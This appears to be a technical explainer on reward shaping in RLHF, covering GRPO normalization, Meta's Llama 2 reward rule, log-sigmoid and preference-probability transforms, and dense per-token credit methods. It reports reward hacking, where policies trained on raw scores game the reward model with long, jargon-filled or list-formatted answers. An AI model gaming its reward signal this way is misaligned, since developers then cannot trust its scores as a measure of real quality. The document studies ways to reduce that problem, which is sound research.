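The mean and standard deviation are computed over the scores of the responses to prompt *x*. Subtracting the mean completely removes the prompt shift, which a fixed offset cannot do. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, argues that normalization keeps the training signal reliable, even when rewards are sparse, by emphasizing differences between responses to the same prompt.

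Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation differs from dividing all scores by one number. GRPO normally puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, so the division doesn't affect the penalty. By the same algebra as before, the effective KL coefficient for a prompt is β times that prompt's standard deviation, and no single change to β has the same effect on every prompt. A, B and C have a standard deviation of 1.22, and their advantages are 1.22, 0 and -1.22. Three nearly identical responses with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 have the same advantages, so GRPO updates the policy just as strongly on differences that may be noise, and the effective penalty is 150 times weaker.

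With two responses per prompt, normalization removes the size of the gap between their scores. Each score is half the gap from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the advantages are always 1 and -1. The policy then learns to produce responses that score higher than its others, by any margin. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) compares this to an objective based directly on pairwise preferences. It shows that GRPO would combine preferences much as standard reinforcement learning from human feedback does if developers changed both its normalization and the form of its KL penalty.

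Some developers subtract the group mean but don't divide by the group's standard deviation, a variant called Dr. GRPO. *Nautile-370M* (2026), a small reasoning model, was trained this way to keep very easy and very hard prompts from having too much influence. The 2026 study of text scoring models also subtracted the group mean, but then normalized the advantages across the whole batch. Both methods remove the shift in scores between prompts while still giving large score differences more weight than small ones.

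### Meta's rule for Llama 2

Meta had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and PPO needed one number. Its solution was to choose between the two scores, which it expressed as values from 0 to 1:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ is the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses that the 0.15 threshold flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses. Meta had also tagged the prompts likely to lead to unsafe answers, and it used the safety score for all responses to those prompts, even those above the threshold.

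The tag can greatly affect the reward. The explanation of Ponzi schemes scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Because its safety score is above 0.15, its reward would be based on the helpfulness score without a tag and on the safety score with one.

Meta then applied the logit function, which reverses the sigmoid and so undoes its compression of scores near 0 and 1. For example, 0.98 becomes 3.9 and 0.21 becomes -1.3. Finally, Meta whitened the scores and then subtracted the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for its two larger ones. Whitening before the subtraction changed the balance between the score and the penalty. Meta gave this and stability as its reasons for whitening.

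The rule stops a response's helpfulness from making up for its danger, but the reward changes abruptly at the threshold. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.16 is rewarded purely for helpfulness, while one at 0.14 gets about -1.8 before whitening. The threshold also depends on the zero point of the safety scores, which can't be determined by comparing responses to the same prompt.

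### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues derived a transform by first defining what reinforcement learning should achieve. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want the policy to produce the fine-tuned model's responses on the condition that they are good. Bayes' rule gives this distribution:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\;p(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

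With β = 1 this is the exact conditional distribution, and a smaller β favours good responses more strongly. Reinforcement learning with a reward *u* and a KL penalty leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,e^{u/\beta}$. The two match if *u* is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. The Bradley-Terry formula supplies that probability, so the reward is

$$u(x, y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

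Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Their raw scores differ by 2.31, the difference between their log-odds. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of producing the second response instead of the first by $e^{2.31}$, or about 10. Training on transformed scores multiplies those odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. With β = 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion and 1.09. If the reference is already a good answer, people would see little difference between these two responses, and the reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably.

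The next table shows how much the reward increases from one response to another when B is the reference. The last column is for a response with an implausibly high score of 8.0. The last row uses the sigmoid instead of its logarithm.

| Reward | From C to B | From B to A | From A to a score of 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.50 | 1.50 | 6.00 |
| Log-sigmoid, minus reference | 1.01 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
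| Sigmoid, minus reference | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The log-sigmoid rewards the policy more for improving a poor response than for improving a good one, which is close to what Anthropic's researchers had suggested. The policy also gains little from extremely high scores, where reward hacking is most likely.

The reference score has to be subtracted before the log-sigmoid is applied. Otherwise, a shift that depends on the prompt can move all of that prompt's scores onto the flat or the straight part of the curve. When Wang and colleagues tested each step separately, subtracting the reference made no difference, as expected, because it doesn't change which policy is best. Applying only the log-sigmoid did worse than using the raw scores.

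For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. A stock refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and set the reference at the 85th percentile of the scores. They estimated this percentile by training two small models to predict the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's scores and assuming a normal distribution.

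### Why the transformed scores add up to "and"

If whether a response is helpful enough is independent of whether it is harmless enough, the probability that it is both is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the transformed scores gives the log-probability that the response is both helpful enough and harmless enough.

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores both total about 4.4 relative to the references, because the second response's high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. The chances of being good in both respects are 81% and 45%, so with β = 1 the transformed scores favour the first response by a factor of 1.8.

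The independence assumption applies to judgements of a single response. It would fail if, for example, people who found a response offensive also tended to mark it as unhelpful. The product would then understate the chance that the response is both helpful and harmless. The reference scores also implicitly weight the two rewards. If the reference for helpfulness is low, that reward flattens out early, and training then concentrates on harmlessness.

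Wang and colleagues tested the transform using reward models of 220 million parameters, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. With a single goal, policies trained on transformed scores did better than those trained on raw scores at every distance from the starting model, whether judged by a larger reward model or by a PaLM 2 model that had not seen the preference data. The policies trained on transformed scores also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, two habits that earned high raw scores.

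For both goals together, the sum of transformed scores clearly beat the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores, even when it was used only to pick the best of several responses. Picking from the starting model's own responses leaves little room for reward hacking, so most of that gain probably came from no longer letting a high score on one goal offset a low score on the other.

### Using the preference probability as the reward

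Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed a simpler transform called Preference as Reward. It leaves out the logarithm, so the reward is the predicted probability that people would prefer the policy's response to a reference response from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big)$$

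The experiments used *M* = 10 reference responses per prompt, though one worked about as well. The method follows from the principles that rewards should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. At the start of training, the policy's scores are close to those of the reference responses, where the sigmoid is steepest.

The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, using a reward model that was about 70% accurate. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model. The table gives the results after one pass through the data, with win rates corrected for length:

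| Reward | Win rate (%) | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardized | 0.03 | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.06 |

MT-Bench is a test of two-turn conversations, scored out of 10. Standardizing used a running mean and standard deviation, and min-max rescaling used the running minimum and maximum scores to put rewards between 0 and 1.

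A win rate near zero meant that the policy had stopped giving usable answers. When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, a policy trained on raw scores strung together impressive words about "architectural mosaics" and "cosmic threads."

Clipping's failure is weak evidence against the first principle, that rewards should be limited. This version kept scores within one standard deviation of a running mean, so the limit rose with the policy's scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling did reduce reward hacking.

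Fu and colleagues also found a reason to make the reward level off at high scores. The reward model's predicted probability of beating the reference matched the judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, but less well above that. Their theoretical argument is weaker. They prove that the variance of the policy's total reward can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where γ is the factor by which PPO discounts later rewards. With their setting of 0.999, the limit is one million, which is far too loose to explain why training was stable.

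In a second set of experiments, on Anthropic's helpfulness data with GPT-5-nano as the judge, the new transform's effect depended on the model and the algorithm. PPO with raw scores collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B but not on Qwen3-4B. The transform prevented both collapses and made little difference on Qwen. Under GRPO, its effect was smaller and mixed. Llama's final win rate was about 62% with the transform and 52% without it, while Qwen's was 81% with it and 84% without it.

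The researchers acknowledge that the transform barely improves a policy's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. Two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons and agreed with GPT-5-nano about 75% of the time.

### Is it the shape of the curve or the strength of the penalty?

The log-sigmoid did better than raw scores in both studies, at every distance in the first and by a wide margin in the second. In the second study it still finished slightly below the starting model, although its MT-Bench score was higher than the starting model's.

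The studies also used very different KL coefficients. On helpfulness, Wang and colleagues tried eight for each kind of reward, from about 0.09 to 0.29 for raw scores and from 0.02 to 0.14 for transformed ones. Fu and colleagues used 0.005 for every method in their main comparison. That is about one-eighteenth of the lowest coefficient the earlier study used with raw scores, though coefficients from different reward models aren't strictly comparable. In a separate test with raw scores, Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, and the win rate improved.

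The weak penalty could explain the most puzzling result in the table. Standardizing and min-max rescaling are both linear, yet the policy trained on standardized scores won 0.03% of comparisons and the one trained on min-max scores won 67.0%. A linear change to the scores affects which policy is best only by changing the effective KL coefficient, and min-max rescaling divides the scores by a much larger number. In the reward models that Huang and colleagues trained, the range of scores was about eight times the standard deviation. If the scores here had a similar distribution, min-max rescaling would make the KL penalty about eight times as strong as standardizing would.

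Preference as Reward benefits from the same effect. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the transform shrinks every gap between scores at least fourfold. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the transform's success came from the shape of the curve and how much from a stronger effective penalty. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that shape matters, because they compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. A fair comparison of all these transforms would tune β separately for each one.

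The small effect under GRPO also fits this explanation. Fu and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's lack of a value function, which large rewards can destabilize. But GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any change of scale. With B as the reference, the sigmoid turns the scores of A, B and C into 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.22, 0 and -1.22, the same advantages it computes from the raw scores.

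In an independent test on video generation, applying a sigmoid to the reward stalled training. *SHIFT* (2026) trained a video generator with rewards from networks that output an unbounded score, and compared the raw score with its sigmoid, subtracting the group mean in both cases. The sigmoid shrank the advantages almost to zero. Training on raw scores worked, with the advantages clipped to a fixed range for stability.

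This doesn't contradict the results for text, because the video experiment applied the sigmoid without first subtracting a reference score. Scores of 6, 7 and 8 all become probabilities between 0.997 and 1, so the policy can learn almost nothing from the differences between them. Fu and colleagues likewise found that a sigmoid without a reference did much worse than one with a single reference response.

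## Getting per-token rewards out of a sequence-level score

A reward model scores a response only once it is complete. If response A is 200 tokens long, its score of 2.0 doesn't show which of those 200 choices made it good. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Apart from the KL penalty, the reward for token *t* of a response with *T* tokens is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

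In PPO, the value function has to learn from many scored responses which partial texts tend to lead to high scores. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a false claim in an otherwise good answer becomes more likely along with the rest of the answer.

OpenAI's Atari system avoided this problem because its network learned a reward for every step. A text reward model learns only from whole responses, but it produces a hidden state at every token before it computes the score. Several methods use these intermediate results to build a dense reward, one given at many tokens instead of only at the end.

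### Differences between prefix scores

A prefix is the part of a response written so far. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the score head at every token and reward each token with the change in the output:

$$\tilde{r}_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Shorten response A to four tokens, and suppose the head gives these outputs:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
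| Output of the score head | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.7 | -0.5 | 1.6 |

The rewards add up to 2.0 because each intermediate output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The first reward is 0.2 only if the score before the first token counts as zero. That reward then includes the arbitrary prompt shift. If all four outputs were 7 higher, the first reward would be 7.2 and the other three would stay the same. RED instead subtracts the head's output at the end of the prompt. If that output is -0.3, the first reward is 0.5 and the total is 2.3. A shift that raised every output equally, including this one, would cancel, but the loss never trains the head at the end of a prompt, so the output there is arbitrary too.

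In the equation and code that Li and colleagues give, RED reuses the reward model's existing score head and involves no further training. It therefore adds almost no computation, since the network already computes all the hidden states. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey by Zhang (2026), mistakenly describes RED as training a small probe on those hidden states by linear regression.

They tested it with PPO on general questions and on summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the average reward-model score of the trained policies, and the percentage of comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model that they won minus the percentage they lost, with GPT-4 as the judge:

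| Task and base model | Score, end reward | Score, differences | GPT-4 margin, end reward | GPT-4 margin, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA 7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, Llama 3 8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA 7B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, Llama 3 8B | 1.88 | 1.99 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
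| Summaries, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 1.67 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

The score rose in all six cases (by only 0.004 for LLaMA summaries), but GPT-4's margin clearly improved in only three. Some of the extra reward therefore seems to come from optimizing the reward model better without improving the responses.

### When a dense reward leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that an extra reward never changes the best policy if it has this form:

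$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s* is the text before a token, *s′* is the text after it, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ can be any function of the text so far. Adding these extra rewards is called potential-based shaping. With no discounting (γ = 1), the intermediate potentials cancel when the extra rewards are summed. If a finished response has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ of the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt and so, like a prompt shift, can't affect which policy is best.

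Prefix differences have this form if the potential of an unfinished response is its prefix score. The last token of response A then receives the ordinary reward of 2.0 plus an extra reward of 0 − 0.4, for a total of 1.6. Li and colleagues are therefore right that their method preserves the best policy, even if the prefix scores are random numbers. The result requires γ = 1, because a plain difference has no discount factor.

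They also prove in the appendix that shaping leaves every advantage unchanged when the value function is exact. Suppose responses that begin with A's first three tokens get an average final score of 1.5. If the only reward comes at the end, the fourth token's advantage is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. With prefix differences, the token's reward is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 and the expected reward is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, so its advantage is still 0.5.

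Any benefit must therefore come during training, while the value function is still inaccurate. Shaping has the same effect as initializing the value function to the potential. This leaves the value function less to learn if prefix scores forecast the final score well, but if they are noise, it has to learn to cancel them. This dense reward can make training faster or more stable and may help it find a better policy, but it doesn't change the goal.

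One of RED's results fits this explanation. Prefix differences raised the LLaMA policy's score on general questions by 2.02 under PPO but by only 0.33 under RLOO, which has no value function.

### Dividing the score by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention weights instead. The method takes the last layer's weights at the final token, averages them over the attention heads, rescales them to add up to 1 over the response, and uses them to divide the final score:

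$$\hat{r}_t = b\,\alpha_t\,R(x, y) + (1 - b)\,r_t$$

α is a token's share of the attention, $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, which is zero until the last token, and *b* sets how much of the score to spread out. If A's four tokens have shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 and *b* is 1, their rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 1.2.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score. If a good response has a positive score, even a bad phrase in it gets a positive reward. The sign also depends on the arbitrary prompt shift. Lowering all the scores for this prompt by 3 points would put A at -1.0 and make all four token rewards negative, although A would still beat B and C by as much as before.

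Chan and colleagues present the method as potential-based shaping, where the potential is the final score multiplied by the attention on the tokens so far. But neither quantity is known until the response is finished, so the potential doesn't depend on the prefix alone. The argument works only if the policy always continues a given prefix in the same way, but policies in training sample their continuations.

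The best policy stays the same for a simpler reason. The rewards for each response add up to its original score, so every policy has the same expected total as before. This applies to the formula above, but the paper also gives a version that adds the attention rewards to the full end reward. That doubles the total, which has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL penalty.

Equal totals still don't guarantee that PPO moves towards the best policy. PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that token onwards, which assumes that earlier rewards don't depend on it. Attention rewards break this assumption. Suppose the last token could be either of two words, which would give the response a score of 2.0 or 1.0. If the better word gets 25% of the attention and the worse one 90%, their rewards are 0.5 and 0.9, so PPO would favour the worse word. The better word's other 1.5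 points go to earlier tokens and don't count towards this choice. Prefix differences avoid this problem because they subtract the same prefix score from both 2.0 and 1.0.

Chan and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with small and medium-sized models. They also tried splitting the score evenly over all the tokens, which adds no information about which ones mattered. The table gives the average reward during training:

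| Task | Policy | End reward | Even split | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Helpful answers | OpenLLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, the attention method matched ordinary training's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. On helpful answers, an AI judge preferred the attention method's responses to those from ordinary training 69% of the time. But the even split achieved 86% of the gain in reward on that task, so most of the improvement came from having rewards at every token rather than from how those rewards were divided among tokens.

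The even split also helped with long texts. When the researchers had GPT-2 write longer reviews of up to 160 tokens, training with an end reward often collapsed, while training with any of the dense rewards stayed stable. They hadn't tuned the settings much, so training with an end reward might also work at these lengths with better tuning.

An independent test by Li and colleagues was less favourable. On general questions with LLaMA 7B, attention rewards gave an average score of -0.43, compared with 1.46 for ordinary PPO.

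### Shapley values

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, divide the score with a method from game theory. They treat the pieces of a response as players who earn the score together. A piece's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the pieces could join:

$$\text{SV}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

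*P* is the set of all *N* pieces, *S* is a group of them that doesn't include piece *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the reward model's score for the text with all pieces outside *S* replaced by blanks. An empty response has a value of zero by definition.

Suppose A has two sentences. The first scores 0.8 alone, the second 0.4, and the two together 2.0. The first sentence adds 0.8 if it joins first and 1.6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.2. The second adds 0.4 or 1.2, so its value is 0.8. The two values always add up to the full score. If every score were 7 points higher, the values would be 4.7 and 4.3, because this method spreads the prompt shift evenly over the pieces.

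Shapley values can be negative, unlike attention shares. One film review calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". The word "moving" got +4.0 and "powerful" got +2.2, while the words about disturbing scenes got negative values. The attention method gave much of the credit to the final full stop.

The method requires a lot of computation, because twenty pieces can form more than a million groups and each group needs a score. To reduce the number of scores, SCAR can use phrases or whole sentences as the pieces instead of tokens. It also uses an approximation called the Owen value, which treats distant pieces as fixed blocks, so the number of scores grows with the square of the number of pieces instead of exponentially. Even so, 1,000 training steps on summaries took 48 GPU hours with tokens as the pieces and 7 with phrases. The two versions performed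 about equally well, although Cao and colleagues had enough compute for only one run of each in this comparison.

The next table gives the trained policies' average scores on new prompts:

| Task | End reward | Even split | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

An AI judge preferred the Shapley policy's summaries to those from ordinary training 61% of the time, and its answers 56% of the time. Against the attention method, the figures were 60% and 55%. These improvements are much smaller than you would expect from the scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 2.75 between two summaries would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one 94% of the time.

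The even split's results also show how much these experiments can vary. Chan and colleagues found that it did worse than an end reward on film reviews and better on helpful answers. Cao and colleagues found the reverse, even though they used Chan and colleagues' implementation for both tasks. Chan and colleagues reported averages over training, while Cao and colleagues reported final results, which may explain part of the difference.

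SCAR's proof that it preserves the best policy refers to potential-based shaping but shows only that each response's total reward is unchanged. This is enough to preserve the best policy. But a piece's Shapley value depends on the text after it, so PPO can misjudge a choice in the same way as with attention rewards.

### Are the scores of unfinished text just noise?

The main objection to prefix scores is that an ordinary reward model isn't trained to produce them. The loss applies only at the last token, so the outputs before it need not reflect the quality of the text. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis proposal by one of SCAR's developers, criticizes earlier methods for this and proposes Shapley values as the solution. But SCAR also scores incomplete texts, and a response with words missing from the middle is probably even less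 like the reward model's training data than one that stops early. The SCAR paper lists this among its limitations.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) measured this problem in ordinary reward models, trained on 90% of a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs and tested on the rest. Given only the first half of each response, models with up to 8 billion parameters picked the better response 48% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 backbone, the output typically jumped by about 3.0 from one token to the next, which is as large as the whole gap between the scores of responses A and C.

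In partial reply, Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's token rewards. The noise had the same standard deviation as the rewards within each response, and they adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. Training still worked better than with a single reward at the end. This shows that the method tolerates errors in the token rewards, but it also weakens the claim that the method works by finding the tokens that matter.

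### Training prefix scores to predict the final score

Nikulkov's solution, temporally coherent reward modeling, trains the reward model so that its output at every token predicts the final score. The architecture and the data stay the same. In the ideal case, the output at a prefix equals the average final score of all its possible continuations:

$$R(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y) \mid x, y_{\le t}\big]$$

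If half of a prefix's continuations get a final score of 2.0 and half get -1.0, the prefix should score 0.5, the average. A decoder is well suited to scoring prefixes because its causal mask already limits each hidden state to the text so far.

The method adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for both the chosen and the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{look}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big(R_t - \text{sg}[R_T]\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \big(R_{t-1} - \text{sg}[R_t]\big)^2$$

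$R_t$ is the output after *t* tokens. The lookahead term pulls every output towards the final score, and the smoothness term pulls each output towards the next one. Here sg (stop-gradient) means training treats the target as a fixed number, so neither term directly pulls the final score towards the noisy outputs before it.

For the outputs 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 2.0, the lookahead loss is 1.8² + 1.1² + 1.6² = 7.01, and the smoothness loss is 0.7² + 0.5² + 1.6² = 3.30. Nikulkov gave them weights of 0.01 and 0.1, so together they add 0.40 to the loss.

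Squared errors are suitable because the mean of a set of outcomes minimizes the average squared distance to them. The two terms also match the two standard ways of training a value function, which use either the final reward or the next prediction as the target, so a reward model trained this way is also a value function. If its predictions were exact, each prefix difference would equal that token's advantage, at least for a policy whose outputs were distributed like the training data.

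The table compares accuracy in percent for ordinary and temporally coherent models:

| Backbone | Ordinary, full response | Coherent, full response | Ordinary, first half | Coherent, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 50.4 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.9 |
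| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 84.7 |

At 32 billion parameters, accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, with no loss of accuracy on complete ones. Most of the improvement seems to come from the lookahead term. In separate tests on the Llama backbone, this term alone raised accuracy on half-finished responses to 77.9%, compared with 61.1% for the smoothness term alone. But the weights on these terms have to stay small. With ten times the lookahead weight, accuracy on complete responses fell to 88.3%.

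For comparison, Nikulkov adapted an earlier text-classification technique to reward models. It did nearly as well on the 14-billion-parameter backbone, with 86.3% at the midpoint. This suggests that training the intermediate outputs at all matters more than the exact form of the loss.

The gain also depends on the data. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, midpoint accuracy rose only from 53.3% to 66.1%, and accuracy on full responses was about 72% for both kinds of model. Many pairs in the main dataset can probably be told apart from the first few sentences, for example by their style.

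The prefix scores are also only approximate averages. Nikulkov found that when a prefix score was high, the final score tended to be higher still, so the prefix score changes too little in response to the text so far. The scores can still locate some errors. When a response listed the Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed. An ordinary model's score fluctuated throughout.

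### One network for rewards and expected rewards

PPO normally needs both a reward model and a value function. Nikulkov trained Llama 3.1 8B with a single frozen, temporally coherent model in both roles. Peak GPU memory fell by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, and the time per step fell by 19%, from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds. The policy's KL divergence from its starting model was also 26% lower, and the policy earned a similar score from a separate reward model.

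In a second version, Nikulkov trained a small LoRA adapter on top of the frozen model to serve as the value function. This saved as much memory but made each step 2% slower. An AI judge preferred this version's responses in 33.7% of comparisons and ordinary PPO's in 34.3%, a difference well within chance. The judge didn't evaluate the frozen version, so only reward-model scores suggest that it preserves quality.

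These runs still used a reward only at the end of the response. In the frozen version, this is equivalent to training on prefix differences with no value function. With Nikulkov's settings, PPO computed each token's advantage as the final score minus the score of the prefix before that token. For A's third token, this is 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1, which is also the sum of the last two prefix differences, −0.5 and 1.6.

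A value function trained in the usual way took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, while the coherent model was accurate from the start. Holding the policy fixed for the first 25 steps to let an ordinary value function become accurate led to a worse policy, because the policy was not trained during those steps.

### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a worked solution to a mathematics problem, or recognize that there is none. It combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions into one score out of 100. Some models learn this from data in which people or other models have labelled every step. Nikulkov instead trained on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right, then looked for steps where the output dropped:

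| Model | Labels used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | Every step | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Every step | 73.5 |
| Temporally coherent, 8B | Final answer | 44.9 |
| Implicit reward model, 8B | Final answer | 43.2 |
| Attention method, 8B | Final answer | 24.7 |

The comparison with attention is particularly informative because Nikulkov took the attention weights from the same mathematics-trained network, so the two methods differ only in how they read that network. The advantage over the implicit reward model is small. Training on good step labels works clearly better, and the 7-billion-parameter result shows that model size isn't the main reason. But step labels don't guarantee good results. Two other models of about 8 billion parameters were trained with them and scored below 30.

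The training data also mattered a great deal. A temporally coherent model trained on general preferences scored only 23.7, so the method doesn't make an ordinary reward model reliable at checking mathematics.

### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that people judge claims and sentences rather than tokens, and that dividing a noisy score too finely makes training unstable. Their method works in two stages:

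1. It replaces each sentence with alternative versions and records how much the reward model's score changes. From these changes, it estimates how strongly each sentence affects the score, then uses a formula based on Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared gain, to give every sentence a positive share.
2. A small network, trained along with the policy, divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

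If A's two sentences have shares of 60% and 40%, they receive 1.2 and 0.8 of its 2 points. A token with a quarter of the first sentence's share receives 0.3 points. All the shares are positive, so this method, like attention, can't mark one sentence as good and another as bad. In training, the researchers use the shares to adjust the response's advantage instead of its raw score, so the sign depends on whether the response did better than expected rather than on the prompt shift.

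Gemma 2 9B was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and GPT-4o-mini compared the results. The new policy won 53% to 37% against ordinary training, 52% to 38% against the attention method, and 48% to 43% against SCAR, with the rest tied. When a reward model was the judge, it beat SCAR by only 46% to 44%.

The evidence that sentences are the right unit is mixed. Under aggressive training settings, the version that divided credit only among tokens was less stable early on. But with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method beat the sentence-only version by 55% to 35% and the token-only version by 49% to 42%. Dividing credit among tokens therefore seems to have helped the final policy more than dividing it among sentences. The full method also moved furthest from the starting model, so part of its higher reward may reflect stronger optimization.

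### Testing credit by changing the text

Zhang's survey, which covers research up to July 2026, gives a stricter definition of credit. A token's credit is the change in the expected final reward when another token takes its place and the policy continues from there:

$$\text{credit}_t = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim q}\,[R \mid s_t, a']$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before the token, $a_t$ is the token the policy chose, and $q$ is the distribution that supplies the alternatives. By this standard, learned value functions and other models' judgements are only proxies until someone checks them against actual continuations.

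Some methods generate those continuations directly. VinePPO, which the survey describes, has the policy finish the response several times from each prefix and averages the rewards, so it needs no learned value function. For a single 200-token response, nine continuations from each token would mean generating 1,800 extra texts. The results are still not quite exact, because feeding a prefix back into a language model can give slightly different results from continuing the original run.

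Many newer methods assign credit to units larger than a token because agents, which use tools over many turns, produce much longer records than chatbots. In one setup for software tasks, an agent took about 64 turns and used 131,000 tokens per task. Of the 56 main methods in the survey, 31 deal partly or entirely with agents. Several of these estimate a turn's credit by removing or replacing the turn and comparing the outcomes.
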